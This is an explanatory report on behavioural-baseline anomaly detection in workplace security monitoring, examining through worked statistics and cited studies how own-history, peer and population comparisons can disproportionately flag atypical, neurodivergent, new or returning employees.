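# Behavioural-baseline anomaly detection and the people it flags for being atypical

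## How baseline monitoring works and who counts as atypical

Behavioural-baseline anomaly detection is a monitoring method in which software builds a statistical description of normal behaviour, the baseline, and flags departures from it. Security teams use it to look for stolen passwords and employees who steal data, and banks use related methods to look for card fraud. Vendors sell the version that companies run over their own staff's accounts as user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), where "entity" covers machines such as servers.

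People can depart from the baseline for many innocent reasons. They may work unusual hours, be new to the job, or be neurodivergent, meaning that their cognitive profile differs from the majority's, as with autism, ADHD or Tourette syndrome. Researchers have seldom measured directly whether this kind of monitoring flags such people more often than equally innocent colleagues, so much of the answer has to come from how the systems work, especially what the software compares each person with.

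### Origins

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist, set out the general design in a 1987 paper, *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. The system keeps a statistical profile of each user's past activity, compares every new entry in the computer's activity log with the relevant profile, reports anomalies and updates the profile as it goes. The research institute SRI International then built a prototype of this design, described in *IDES* (Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues, 1988), which monitored a shared computer at the institute. It took 25 measures of each user's session, including processor time, commands typed, errors made and the hours and days of use. It updated the profiles daily and gave older behaviour less weight.

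The design rests on the hypothesis, stated by Lunt and colleagues, that anyone who exploits a weakness in a computer system must use the system abnormally, so unusual patterns of use will reveal intruders. But even if every intrusion were abnormal, most abnormal use could still be innocent.

SRI kept refining the statistics, and *The NIDES Statistical Component* (Javitz and Valdes, 1994) gives the full algorithm of the successor system. Today's products use machine learning and far larger logs, but they still rely on the profile, the comparison and the one-way hypothesis.

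### From a log entry to a flag

Suppose an employee downloads 300 files from the company's cloud storage at 2 a.m. The steps described below come from commercial products and recent research systems.

The storage service first logs the account, action, time, device and internet address. Software then turns this entry into features, which are quantities it can compare. Some features are counts, such as the number of downloads in the session, and others are yes-or-no answers. Microsoft Sentinel, a product for collecting and analysing security logs, records whether an action is uncommon for the user, among the user's peers and in the whole organisation. It does the same for the app, browser, country, device and internet provider. The choice of features determines which kinds of unusual behaviour the software can detect. For example, a download log records an employee's working hours, but not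 their tics or where they look when they think.

Sentinel's baseline covers ten days when it checks whether an action is uncommon for the user, and 180 days when it checks whether the action is uncommon among peers. With a ten-day window, an accountant who performs the same task on the last day of every month could look unusual against their own recent past twelve times a year. Defender for Cloud Apps, which monitors activity in online services, learns for seven days and then compares each session with the past month, including the times when users were active, according to Microsoft's *Create Defender for Cloud Apps anomaly detection policies*. Palo Alto Networks' *Massive file downloads from SaaS service* (2026) gives a training period of 30 days for the company's equivalent download detector.

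The software then scores how far the event lies from the baseline. Sentinel's score runs from 0 to 10 and reflects how likely this user is to take this action, given what the software has learned about the user and their peers, according to Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*. Another common technique, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high score to any event that can be separated from the rest in a few splits.

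Such a score measures how rare an event is, not the intent behind it. In *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*, Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this kind of detector cannot, on its own, tell an attack from an unusual but legitimate business process. They built their framework at the bank Wells Fargo and tested a reduced form of it on login records from Los Alamos, where a "red team" had staged authorised attacks. Given one attack event and one ordinary event, their detector scored the attack higher about 73% of the time, compared with 76% for two simple methods and 50% for random guessing.

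Someone must also choose the threshold, the score above which the system raises a flag. Ghantasala and colleagues set theirs by an alert budget, the number of alerts the analysts have time to review. This is sensible, but it means that if the budget allows fifty alerts a day, the system will flag the fifty most unusual events even on days when nobody in the company has done anything wrong.

In Defender for Cloud Apps, the flag for the 2 a.m. download would be an alert named "Unusual file download (by user)". Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks do not treat this kind of flag as strong evidence. Microsoft lists it among "low-fidelity" detections, which may not merit an alert but can give an investigator context, and Palo Alto Networks grades its own version "informational".

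The last step is review by a person, usually an analyst in a security team. Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts* advises the analyst to list the downloaded files and ask their owner how sensitive they are. If someone other than the legitimate user downloaded them, the analyst should suspend the account and reset the password. If the user simply had reason to download more than usual, or backup software did it, the analyst should dismiss the alert. However, administrators can set Defender to act automatically when it raises an alert, before anyone reviews it. Sentinel tags users who have recent anomalies and displays the top three from the past 30 days on each user's page, so the next analyst to open the page for any reason will see them.

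### Own history, peers, population

Each of Sentinel's three yes-or-no answers corresponds to a different comparison. Own-history comparison scores a person's behaviour against their own past. Peer comparison scores it against people the software or an administrator classes as similar, such as those in the same role. Population comparison scores it against everyone monitored, or against a fixed standard of normal conduct.

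Each comparison flags different people. Suppose the employee behind the 2 a.m. download has worked at night for three years in a team that otherwise keeps office hours. Own-history comparison doesn't flag the download, but peer comparison does, and it will flag the next one too. The result of population comparison depends on the rest of the company. If it runs a night shift in a warehouse, 2 a.m. may be a common hour. Now suppose the same download comes from an employee who has never before worked past six, in a team of engineers who are often on call at night. Own-history comparison flags it and peer comparison does not. Whether anomaly detection is hard on atypical people therefore depends on which comparison the system makes.

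Most workplace products compare users with both their own past behaviour and other people's, which makes the products harder to predict from outside. Microsoft builds Sentinel's baselines from each user's own history, their peers and the organisation as a whole. Proofpoint's *Anomaly Detection* describes a product that uses two medians, one for the user and one for all users at the customer organisation. A research system, *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026), keeps a moving average of each user's activity, trains an isolation forest for each user and role, and scores data exports only when a user is a marked outlier among people in a similar role. It also lowers the risk score of anyone whose behaviour follows a regular pattern, even an odd one, so people without regular habits don't benefit.

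How a system combines the comparisons matters as much as which ones it uses. IDES flagged a user who deviated either from their own past or from the norm of any group they belonged to. The hybrid system's export rule, by contrast, does not flag behaviour that is ordinary for the user's role, even when another comparison shows a deviation.

### Consistent, variable and new

"Atypical" here describes people whose measured behaviour is statistically unusual for any innocent reason. They include at least three groups, which monitoring affects differently.

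Some people are unusual but consistent, such as a night worker, or an analyst who uses an obscure editor for everything or always downloads a whole archive where colleagues open one file. Own-history comparison works well for them because their past behaviour predicts what they do now. Peer and population comparison can flag them indefinitely, since one person's habits barely shift the average of a large group.

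Other people vary a great deal from one occasion to the next. They may work fourteen hours on Tuesday and two on Wednesday, or ignore a project for weeks and then download all of it in an evening. Statisticians call this variation spread. Software that compares such people with their own history can flag them rarely if it allows for each person's spread, or often if it gives everyone the same margin. Software that compares them with their peers may flag their busy days but miss the quiet ones.

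The remaining people are new, or their lives have just changed. A recent hire has a thin history, meaning too few past observations for a reliable personal baseline, and almost everything they do in the first week is new for that account. Someone back from parental leave, newly bereaved or on different medication has plenty of history, but it describes a routine they no longer keep. Own-history comparison works worst in these cases. Peer comparison may not flag them if their new behaviour resembles that of their colleagues.

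The designers of IDES knew about these differences, but their concern was that guilty users would escape detection. Lunt and colleagues gave several reasons for adding group profiles to individual ones. A user might be so consistently abusive that the abuse looked normal for them, so erratic that no single act stood out, or active too rarely for the system to build a profile. But an innocent person's behaviour can have the same statistical pattern as that of the consistent abuser or the erratic user, and group profiles flag both. The report describes the group profile as enforcing a degree of "socially acceptable" conformance to group norms, and peer comparison does enforce those norms on anyone who does not conform.

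IDES also let administrators partly account for unusual schedules. They could keep a separate profile for the working days of someone who normally came in only on Mondays and Tuesdays, and could switch off the time-of-day measures for people who normally worked at any hour. Microsoft similarly lets administrators exclude frequent travellers from alerts about unfamiliar countries. Such adjustments depend on somebody knowing about the pattern and thinking it worth the trouble. People may find it harder to tell the security team about a diagnosis than about a business trip.

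A neurodivergent person may fall into any of these groups or none, because a diagnosis does not determine a pattern of logged behaviour. One autistic employee may keep an unusual but consistent routine, while another keeps the same hours as everyone else. An employee with ADHD may or may not work in bursts. A person with Tourette syndrome may have tics that a webcam records but a login log does not. Any of them may also be new employees. These examples illustrate only what is possible, not how common each case is. A claim that monitoring flags neurodivergent people therefore needs evidence about both the people and the behaviour the system measures.

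### Counting flags

Four quantities describe how a system treats a group, and people often confuse them. The table uses invented counts for a company of 10,000 where typical and atypical employees are equally likely to be doing something wrong and the system catches half the wrongdoers in each group.

| | Typical employees | Atypical employees | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
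| Doing wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Flagged and doing wrong | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Flagged and innocent | 180 | 99 | 279 |
| **Base rate** | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| **Flag rate** | 2.1% | 10.0% | 2.9% |
| **False-positive rate** | 2.0% | 9.9% | 2.8% |
| **Precision** | 4.8% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

The base rate is the share of monitored people who are doing what the system looks for. The flag rate is the share of a group that the system flags, guilty or not. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent people whom the system flags. In this company, it flags 99 of the 998 innocent atypical employees, or 9.9%. Precision is the share of flags that point to real wrongdoing. Of the 100 flags on atypical employees in this company, one points to a wrongdoer, so precision is 1%.

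Atypical employees make up a tenth of this workforce but more than a third of the innocent people flagged. The company-wide false-positive rate of 2.8% doesn't show this disparity. An analyst has to count false positives separately for each group to measure it, which means knowing who is in each group.

The false-positive rate is the fairest measure of the burden on innocent people, but it is hard to obtain because a company rarely establishes that the people it never investigated were innocent. An auditor can calculate the flag rate without knowing who was innocent. Where wrongdoing is rare, the two rates are nearly equal, as in the table, so the auditor can use the flag rate instead.

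Vendors' labels can further distort the count of false positives. Microsoft asks analysts to sort alerts into true positives, false positives and "benign true positives", which involve suspicious activity that turns out not to be malicious. If the system flags an employee for connecting from an unfamiliar country and the employee really is travelling there, the alert is a benign true positive. By the definition above, though, the employee is a false positive, because they are innocent and the system flagged them. A company that counted only the alerts its analysts labelled "false positive" would leave this employee out.

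Vendors and researchers agree that false positives are numerous. Microsoft's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* lists them among the method's challenges. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that in insider-threat detection, both rule-based systems and learned models still produce far more false positives than analysts can review. The paper proposes AI agents that would read user activity, build models of normal behaviour for each user and role, and explain why an event looks suspicious. These agents might judge context better, but they would still compare people with their own past and with their peers. Neither source breaks the false positives down by the kind of person flagged.

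### Which systems use which comparison

Personal baselines are most common in workplace security software, which usually combines them with peer and organisation-wide baselines. Payment-fraud systems also commonly score a purchase against the cardholder's own spending and against patterns across all customers.

In this report's terms, exam proctoring and welfare-fraud detection rely mostly on population comparison rather than on a person's own baseline. Proctoring software watches a candidate through a webcam and typically applies a fixed idea of exam behaviour: eyes on the screen, little movement, no talking. It usually has no record of how the candidate behaves in other exams. Welfare-fraud systems tend to score claimants by rules or by models trained on past cases, and seldom compare claimants with their own earlier behaviour.

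This matters because some of the fullest evidence about who gets flagged comes from those two fields, and only part of it applies to workplace monitoring. A finding that proctoring software flags candidates who fidget is relevant to any system that holds everyone to one standard of conduct, but it has little relevance to software that compares people's behaviour with their own from the month before. The features also differ, since a webcam records faces and movement while most workplace logs record files, logins and hours.

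## Comparison with a person's own past

Comparing people with their own past requires two numbers for each kind of behaviour, the person's usual level and how much they normally vary around it. Security vendors present such baselines as a protection against bias because they do not hold anyone to other people's habits. This is largely true for people with steady habits. But the software can flag some innocent people far more often than others if it estimates normal variation from everyone's behaviour instead of the person's own, or if a person's habits change for innocent reasons.

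### The standard score and the moving average

The simplest measure of how unusual a day is for someone is the standard score, or z-score:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Here x is today's value, such as the number of files opened, and the mean and standard deviation describe the person's past days. Suppose an archivist opens 1,000 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 100. A day with 1,150 files has a z-score of 1.5. A two-sided "3-sigma" rule (sigma is the symbol for standard deviation) flags any day that scores above 3 or below −3, which for the archivist means more than 1,300 files or fewer than 700. If the daily counts follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the rule will flag 0.27% of ordinary days, or about two days in three working years.

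The mean has to come from some stretch of the past. Some products use a fixed window, like the ten days in Microsoft Sentinel. Others use an exponentially weighted moving average, which shifts the mean a little every day:

new mean = λ × today's value + (1 − λ) × old mean

The weight λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast older days lose influence on the mean. If λ is 0.1, today counts for 10% of the mean, yesterday for 9% and the day before for 8.1%, and a day's weight halves in just under seven days. If λ is 0.02, the weight takes 34 days to halve. The same method can track the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, by averaging squared distances from the mean.

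### Why steady habits score as normal

Suppose the archivist's colleagues open 200 files on an average day, also with a standard deviation of 100. The archivist then has a z-score of about 8 every day relative to colleagues, which will set off any reasonable alarm. The z-score relative to the archivist's own past is near zero, however odd the habit is. If the archivist opened 5,000 files every day, x and the mean would both rise by 4,000, and the difference between them would stay the same.

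Some detectors treat a personal oddity as a sign of innocence. In *Computer Intrusion* (2001), Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues compared six methods for spotting masqueraders, people who use somebody else's account. They recorded the commands that 50 people typed on a Unix system and spliced in commands from 20 others to simulate intruders. One method scores each block of 100 commands by their rarity among all users. A command that nobody has typed before adds 1 to the score, while one that only this user has typed before subtracts 0.98. An analyst who works in an editor that nobody else uses therefore looks less suspicious each time they open it.

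### The claim that personal baselines remove bias

In *Breaking Bias*, the vendor Securonix argues that a baseline "unique to each user" lets software detect anomalies impartially, without the subjective biases that might otherwise single people out for their job, nationality or unconventional hours. Chris Denbigh-White, chief security officer of the vendor Next DLP, similarly writes in TechRadar's *How bias can undermine insider threat monitoring* that modern tools minimise bias by establishing a baseline of normal behaviour and highlighting departures from it.

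The argument holds for the archivist and for anyone who keeps steady night hours. Having software pick the cases also limits one kind of prejudice, because an analyst who distrusts a colleague over their nationality has less influence. But a formula that uses no information about identity can still burden a group unfairly, by flagging people with erratic habits more often than people with regular ones.

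The vendors' advice suggests that they don't rely on the personal baseline alone. Securonix recommends adjustable settings so that the software does not misclassify remote work, flexible hours or travel as suspicious. A person who had always worked flexible hours would not need such a setting if the software compared them only with their own past and allowed for the normal variation in their hours. Denbigh-White warns that a system programmed to associate unusual hours with suspicious activity may not account for a flexible working agreement. Neither vendor gives flag rates for any group of employees. Most workplace products also compare people with their peers and the whole company, so they can still flag someone for differing from colleagues, which the personal baseline was supposed to prevent.

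### A spread borrowed from everyone

A system can use a person's own mean and still take the standard deviation from the whole workforce. People who vary more than average then get a margin that is too narrow for them.

Suppose the pooled standard deviation is 100 files and an employee's own is 114.3. The system flags this employee at 300 files from their mean, which is three pooled standard deviations but only 2.62 of their own. Under a normal distribution, 0.87% of days fall beyond that distance, compared with the intended 0.27%, so the system flags this employee about 3.2 times as often as an equally innocent colleague with average spread. With a threshold of four standard deviations, the ratio is about seven. The table gives the results for four employees, assuming a normal distribution and 250 working days a year.

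| Employee's own spread | Innocent days flagged at 3 sigma | Flags per year at 3 sigma | Innocent days flagged at 4 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3% below the pooled value | 0.05% | 0.1 | 0.0003% |
| Equal to the pooled value | 0.27% | 0.7 | 0.006% |
| 14.3% above the pooled value | 0.87% | 2.2 | 0.047% |
| Twice the pooled value | 13.4% | 33 | 4.6% |

These figures are calculated, not measured in a real workforce. The employee 14.3% above the pooled value would still get only about two flags a year for each behaviour the system monitors. The employee with twice the pooled spread would get one every week or two.

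Designers have practical reasons to use other people's data when setting a person's alarm threshold. One method that Schonlau and colleagues tested gave each user a personal average but added the same margin for everyone, because 50 past scores per user were too few to locate each user's own top 1%. Another set a single threshold for all users, at the pooled mean plus three pooled standard deviations. The designers of the rare-command method tried individual thresholds and dropped them, because a common threshold gave a better overall trade-off between false alarms and missed intruders. The overall trade-off is a reasonable way to judge a detector as a whole, but it doesn't show how false alarms are distributed among users.

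The obvious remedy is to estimate each person's spread from their own data. The employee with a standard deviation of 114.3 then gets a margin of 343 files instead of 300, and their flag rate returns to 0.27%. But real misuse by that person becomes harder to detect. If the employee copies 300 files on top of an ordinary day's work, the system has a 50% chance of flagging that day with the pooled margin and a 35% chance with the personal margin. For an employee with twice the pooled spread, the chance with a personal margin is 7%.

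A pooled spread gives the system the same chance of catching a theft of this size whoever commits it, but employees whose behaviour varies more get more false alarms. A personal spread equalises the false alarms but makes the system less likely to catch thefts by the most variable employees. An employer that chooses the pooled spread is in effect asking these employees to put up with extra flags for the sake of better protection against theft.

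### Are people with ADHD or autism more variable?

The borrowed spread disadvantages neurodivergent people only if they vary more in whatever the software measures. Psychologists have closely studied one narrow kind of variability, which is variation in how long people take to press a button.

Schachar, Dupuis and colleagues (2022), in *Autism Spectrum Disorder and Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, tested 423 young people with ADHD, 261 with autism and 162 controls, all aged 6 to 17. The participants with ADHD or autism came from hospital and university clinics. Each participant saw an X or an O on a screen and pressed the matching button as quickly as possible, except on a quarter of the trials, when a tone signalled them to hold back. The standard deviation of response times was 14.3% greater in the ADHD group than among controls, and 10.8% greater in the autism group, but average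 response times did not differ. With this pattern, a detector that compared each person with their own mean would look fair, but it would be unfair to the more variable groups if it judged deviations from that mean by a spread pooled across everyone.

The researchers repeated the test with nearly 16,000 young visitors to a science museum, using diagnoses reported by families. The differences were 7.2% for ADHD and 11.4% for autism. We can't assume that the same percentages hold for daily behaviour at work. If they did, a 3-sigma rule with a pooled spread would flag people in these groups on between 0.5% and 0.9% of the days on which they did nothing wrong, compared with 0.27% for people with average spread.

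The result for autism may partly reflect ADHD, since many autistic people have both. When Schachar and colleagues adjusted for parents' ratings of ADHD traits, the autism group's excess in the clinic sample shrank from 10.8% to 2.9% and was no longer statistically significant. In the museum sample, an excess of 6.8% remained, but it did not meet the study's strict standard for significance. Two other studies had similar results. Adamo, Hodsoll and colleagues (2018), in *Ex-Gaussian, Frequency and Reward Analyses Reveal Specificity of Reaction Time Fluctuations*, analysed about 1,100 twins aged 7 to 10 and found that variability was associated with ADHD traits but, after adjusting for those, not with autistic traits. Seernani, Damania and colleagues (2020), in *Visual search in ADHD, ASD and ASD + ADHD*, asked 85 children aged 10 to 13 to find a word in a grid. Only the groups with ADHD symptoms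 were unusually variable, and the children with autism alone were better at the search.

There are good reasons to doubt that these numbers apply to work logs. The participants were children and teenagers. The tasks measured differences of fractions of a second over a few minutes, whereas a security log might count files per day or record the hour of a login. Those measures depend on deadlines, meetings and managers as well as on attention. Motivation also mattered in the twin study, where the link between inattention and variability weakened and lost statistical significance when the children could win points towards a prize. The groups also overlap a good deal, and Schachar and colleagues caution that the differences are not strong or specific enough to substitute for a diagnosis.

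The gap at work could also be larger. The researchers excluded invalid tests, which were more common among participants with ADHD or autism, so they think their figures understate the difference. The studies make it plausible that some people with ADHD vary more in their behaviour at work. They give weaker support for this in autistic people without ADHD, and they don't provide a figure for estimating how many real flags would result.

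In the twin study, Adamo and colleagues separated ordinary variation from occasional very slow responses, and inattention was associated mainly with the slow ones. If a person's working days follow a similar pattern, with many ordinary days and a few extreme ones, a threshold based on their own standard deviation will still produce excess flags, even if that standard deviation is estimated correctly. For example, an employee's daily downloads might follow an exponential distribution, a standard model for quantities with many small values and a few very large ones. The employee would then be more than three standard deviations from their own mean on 1.8% of days, nearly seven times the rate for a normal distribution. Designers can reduce the excess by taking logarithms of the counts or by setting the threshold at a percentile of the person's own past, but estimating an extreme percentile requires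 a lot of past data.

### When someone changes for innocent reasons

A personal baseline goes out of date when someone's routine changes. A bereavement or a change of medication can cause this, but so can a new job in the same company, which brings unfamiliar folders, or dictation software, which changes how a person types. Some of these changes are accommodations, which are adjustments an employer makes for a disabled employee. An accommodation is supposed to change how the person works, so comparison with their own past is likely to flag it if it affects anything the software measures.

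Suppose an employee normally logs in at 9 a.m., with a standard deviation of 24 minutes, and then agrees with their manager to start at 11 because new medication makes mornings difficult. On the first day, the z-score is 5. If the system uses a moving average with a λ of 0.1 and keeps the spread fixed, the mean moves to 9:12 overnight and the second day scores 4.5. The score drops below the threshold of 3 on the sixth day, after the system has flagged the employee five times. With a λ of 0.02, the system flags them for 26 working days, or more than five weeks.

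No single value of λ suits both a permanent change and a recurring one. Someone whose illness comes and goes may start work at 9 a.m. in some months and at 11 a.m. in others. With a fast average, the system loses each pattern after a switch and flags every return to it. A slow average that covers both patterns has a mean of 10 a.m. and a standard deviation of about 65 minutes, so the system flags neither starting time, but it also misses a thief who logs in with this person's password at 1 p.m.

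Faster learning also helps intruders. If the system updates the baseline with all the activity it records, the behaviour of an intruder who stays long enough becomes part of the normal pattern. Designers therefore often exclude suspicious data from the update. For the employee with the later start, this would be the worst choice, because the system would flag each 11 o'clock login, leave it out of the baseline and flag the next one, until somebody intervened.

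Schonlau and colleagues ran into a version of this problem because their four main methods all withheld suspicious data from their updates in some way. With high-scoring blocks excluded from the record of normal behaviour, the average scores in that record tended to fall. The thresholds fell with them, and the methods eventually began to flag ordinary variation as a sign of an intruder. This affected all the methods to some degree, but especially the one that gave each user a personal average and a common margin. That method worked better without updating, while two others improved with it.

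Computer scientists have long known about this kind of change, which they call concept drift. Lane and Brodley, in *Approaches to Online Learning and Concept Drift for User Identification*, designed a detector that keeps learning because a legitimate user's behaviour changes. Yet Sen (2014), in *Using instance-weighted naive Bayes for adapting concept drift in masquerade detection*, reported that few methods for detecting masqueraders took drift into account, and that the usual remedy, updating the profile, depends on the detector correctly identifying innocent data.

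Research on behavioural biometrics, which recognise people by how they type, walk or move a mouse, gives some idea of how much drift affects error rates. In *Security Analysis of Behavioural Biometrics for Continuous Authentication*, Eberz (2018) compared two ways of testing such systems. One trains the system on the first half of a recording and tests it on the second, as in real use. The other draws the training data at random from the whole recording, so the system learns in advance how people's behaviour changes. The random method gave error rates up to 80% lower. The difference was greatest in data gathered over longer periods, such as two weeks, and small in mouse data that Eberz collected over a short time. Many published tests used the random method, so their error rates are probably too low for people whose behaviour shifts after enrolment.

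Smaller, more ordinary changes can matter too. Tey, Gupta and colleagues, in *Keystroke Biometrics* (2014), tested 111 people on two systems that check a user's typing rhythm at login. Both systems rejected genuine users more often under conditions such as background music, exercise and playing a game. The false rejection rate rose by an average of 3.6 percentage points for one system and 5.0 for the other. A tremor or a new painkiller might also disturb a typing profile, although the experiment tested neither.

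### How unevenly the errors fall

A system with a low average error rate may make a few mistakes about everyone or many about a few people. The studies that distinguish these cases date mostly from 2001 to 2018 and mostly concern recognising users, not judging employees. Research continues, and *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) follows typing profiles over eight weeks.

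In the command-line experiment of Schonlau and colleagues, the designers of four methods aimed for false alarms on 1% of innocent blocks, but the actual rates ran from 1.4% to 6.7%. The false alarms often came in long runs for the same person. This would be expected if that person had started a new project or changed how they worked, but the experiment did not establish the cause. A few users set off several methods at once, but in other cases the methods flagged different people, so whether a person looked anomalous depended partly on which statistic the designer chose.

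Tey and colleagues simulated how uneven errors would affect individual users. They assumed that three failed attempts lock an account and that distractions such as music affect half of all logins. On those assumptions, 30% of users would lock themselves out before their fiftieth session. The researchers concluded that typing recognition does not suit everyone, which is not apparent from the average rejection rate.

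The widest comparison covers 16 datasets of eye movements, walking, mouse use and touchscreen gestures. According to *Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication* (2017), errors that fall persistently on the same people are "very common in the wild". Eberz's thesis reports that 82% of volunteers using a mouse on their own computers were never falsely rejected, so all the false rejections fell on the other 18%. With touchscreen gestures, only 5% of users were never falsely rejected, and the errors were spread more evenly. For eye movements, 93% of users were never falsely rejected within a single session, but this fell to 74% over two weeks. Most of these groups were small (10 to 41 people where Eberz reports the size), so the percentages could easily differ in a larger group.

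Eberz argues that concentrating false rejections on a few users may be an advantage, because the designer can find out what went wrong for them and let them log in another way. That is sensible for a login system, where a false rejection is an inconvenience and the user can use a password or fingerprint instead. Insider-threat monitoring may have no equivalent alternative. If the same few employees receive most of the false flags, an analyst who keeps seeing their names may come to treat the repetition as evidence.

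Eberz suggests that some users may fare badly because their behaviour is erratic or the eye tracker was poorly calibrated. Neither explanation is evidence that those users were neurodivergent or disabled.

Killourhy (2012), in *A Scientific Understanding of Keystroke Dynamics*, compared ten methods of recognising typists and found that the best one missed impostors much more often for some users than for others. Killourhy asked 51 people to type the same password 400 times, used the first 200 repetitions to build each person's profile, and set each person's threshold so that the system would reject 5% of the remaining 200. Every user therefore had the same false-alarm rate by design, and users differed only in how often the system failed to notice somebody else typing their password. The best method missed 23.6% of impostor attempts on average, and a statistical model predicted that 95% of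 users would have long-run miss rates between 0% and 63%.

This matches the trade-off in the worked example, where a personal margin equalised false alarms but made misuse harder to detect among people whose behaviour varied more. Spread may not fully explain the differences, since Killourhy also found that impostors who touch-typed were about three times as likely to escape detection. A better algorithm would probably not remove the differences, because the same users' impostors tended to be hard to detect with all ten methods.

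## New people and short histories

A new employee starts with no record of past behaviour for the software to compare against. Even newcomers who behave exactly like their colleagues get more flags at first, because the software has to estimate their usual level of activity and its variation from a few days of data, and because many products also flag anything a user has not done before.

### The 3-sigma rule with a few days of data

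Suppose a new employee's daily file counts follow the same normal distribution as everyone else's in the team, with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100. After n days, the software can only estimate these values from the mean, m, and standard deviation, s, of the employee's counts so far. It flags the next day's count, x, if x is more than 3s from m.

Both estimates can be wrong. The average of a few days usually misses the true mean, which makes the gap between x and m larger than it should be. And if the first few days happen to be alike, s is too small and so is the margin. The t-distribution, a bell curve with fatter tails, allows for both errors. The quantity

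t = (x − m) / (s × √(1 + 1/n))

follows a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and the rule flags the day when t lies beyond 3/√(1 + 1/n) in either direction. With five days of history that limit is 2.74, and a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom exceeds it 5.2% of the time.

| Days of history | Innocent days flagged | Compared with a long history | Margin needed to restore 0.27% |
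|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2% | 19 times | 7.3 × s |
| 10 | 1.9% | 7 times | 4.3 × s |
| 30 | 0.6% | 2.3 times | 3.3 × s |
| Very long | 0.27% | the same | 3 × s |

The newcomer in this calculation does nothing unusual, so the excess false flags come entirely from estimation error. The excess is also short-lived. If the software starts scoring on the sixth working day and updates daily, the newcomer can expect about 0.37 false flags per measure by the end of the thirtieth working day, compared with 0.07 for a colleague with a long history.

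About one in ten newcomers fare much worse than this average, because their first week is so uniform that s is roughly half the true standard deviation or less. If the software keeps that baseline, it will flag them on at least 12% of ordinary days, while a colleague with a more varied first week may get almost no flags.

Factories have the same problem with control charts, which use similar rules to detect production faults. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) describes simulations in which estimated limits made early false alarms more likely, even where the average time between alarms increased. A good average therefore doesn't show that a chart works well or that a monitoring system treats every employee well.

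If the software used the wider margins in the last column of the table, the typical margin after five days of history would be about 680 files, and a newcomer could copy several hundred without triggering the rule. *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) works out such corrections for a chart that tracks variation, and notes that wider limits have a drawback. It recommends at least 100 initial samples, which would take nearly five months to collect at one per workday.

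### First-time flags

A first-time flag marks anything a user has not done before, and it doesn't require an estimate of how much the user's behaviour normally varies. Suppose everyone in a team uses the same 40 apps and shared folders. In an ordinary month, a colleague who has been there three years triggers no first-time flags, while a newcomer doing the same job triggers 40.

Microsoft Sentinel applies this test to many parts of an event, each with its own lookback window. According to Microsoft, the window is 180 days for actions, apps and resources such as files, 90 days for the country a user connects from, and 30 days for the browser, device and internet provider. The ten-day check for whether something is uncommon for the user is separate. Sentinel also marks accounts less than 30 days old, and an analyst might treat an account's newness as an innocent explanation or as another reason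 for suspicion.

These answers feed into Sentinel's score and do not each raise an alert. In *Microsoft Sentinel's AI-driven UEBA ushers in the next era of behavioral analytics*, Shechter and Patil (2025) explain that a user's first sign-in from an uncommon location will not count as an anomaly if such sign-ins are common in the organisation. In a tightly controlled organisation, the same sign-in can count as one. This protects newcomers who behave like their colleagues, but gives less protection to those who bring an unusual browser, app or working pattern.

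### People who return, change jobs or work irregularly

Sentinel builds each baseline only from activity within its window, so "first time" means the first time in that window. It therefore treats anyone who has been away for the whole window as new. The table applies Microsoft's windows to an employee who returns to the same job, equipment and habits.

| Time away | What counts as first-time on return |
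|---|---|
| Two weeks | Nothing, but the ten-day record of common behaviour is empty |
| Six weeks | Browser, device and internet provider |
| Four months | Also the country |
| Seven months | Also actions, apps and resources; Sentinel marks the account dormant |

A contractor who works one week in every two months will appear to have a new browser, device and internet provider at every return, even after years of this work. An employee who prepares the annual accounts will appear to perform some actions for the first time every year.

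According to Microsoft, one of Sentinel's optional rules flags anyone who creates a local computer account today but did not create one in the previous 14 days. A help-desk worker back from three weeks' leave could be flagged for the first account they create. Administrators can list known users for the rule to ignore.

When an employee changes roles, their baseline still describes the old job. The software could restart the history on the day of the move, but the employee would then have as little history as a new hire, and the personnel department would have to supply the date.

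### Grace periods

The simplest remedy is to wait until the software has learned a new user's habits before flagging unusual behaviour. Skyhigh Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Anomalies* describes a 30-day baselining period for new users, during which the product generates no anomalies. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, which looks for risky sign-ins, turns off its detection of unfamiliar sign-in properties for new users during a learning period of at least five days, or longer if it needs more data. Users can re-enter this period after a long absence, which should help people returning from leave.

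Waiting for a fixed number of days doesn't guarantee enough data. Entra's atypical-travel detector learns for 14 days or ten logins, whichever comes first. Someone who logs in five times a day reaches ten logins on the second day, while someone who works one day a fortnight may finish the period with only one day's activity on record. Requiring a minimum number of separate working days would suit both better.

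The first month may also be a poor sample. New employees spend much of it on training and forms, so the baseline may describe their induction, and their real work will then look anomalous when it starts. Until the baseline is ready, that detector is off and can't flag a dishonest newcomer, although other detectors may still be running.

### Borrowing the role's average

Ghantasala and colleagues, whose login-monitoring framework appeared earlier, propose two remedies that don't require waiting. The first is to suppress first-time indicators until an account has a minimum history, so that a new employee's first logins do not all look new. The second, called shrinkage, pulls a newcomer's baseline towards the average for their category of user, such as their role. The formula of Ghantasala and colleagues is, in words:

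baseline = n/(n + κ) × own average + κ/(n + κ) × role average

Here n is the number of events the user has in the baseline window, by default the past 14 days, and κ (kappa) is a constant the designer chooses. When n equals κ, the user's own behaviour and the role's average have equal weight.

In this example, κ = 3, the value in their experiment, and n is the number of days. For a newcomer who resembles colleagues, the role's average of 200 files is accurate from the first day. If the software also uses the role's standard deviation, the chance of a false flag after five days drops from 5.2% to about 0.4%.

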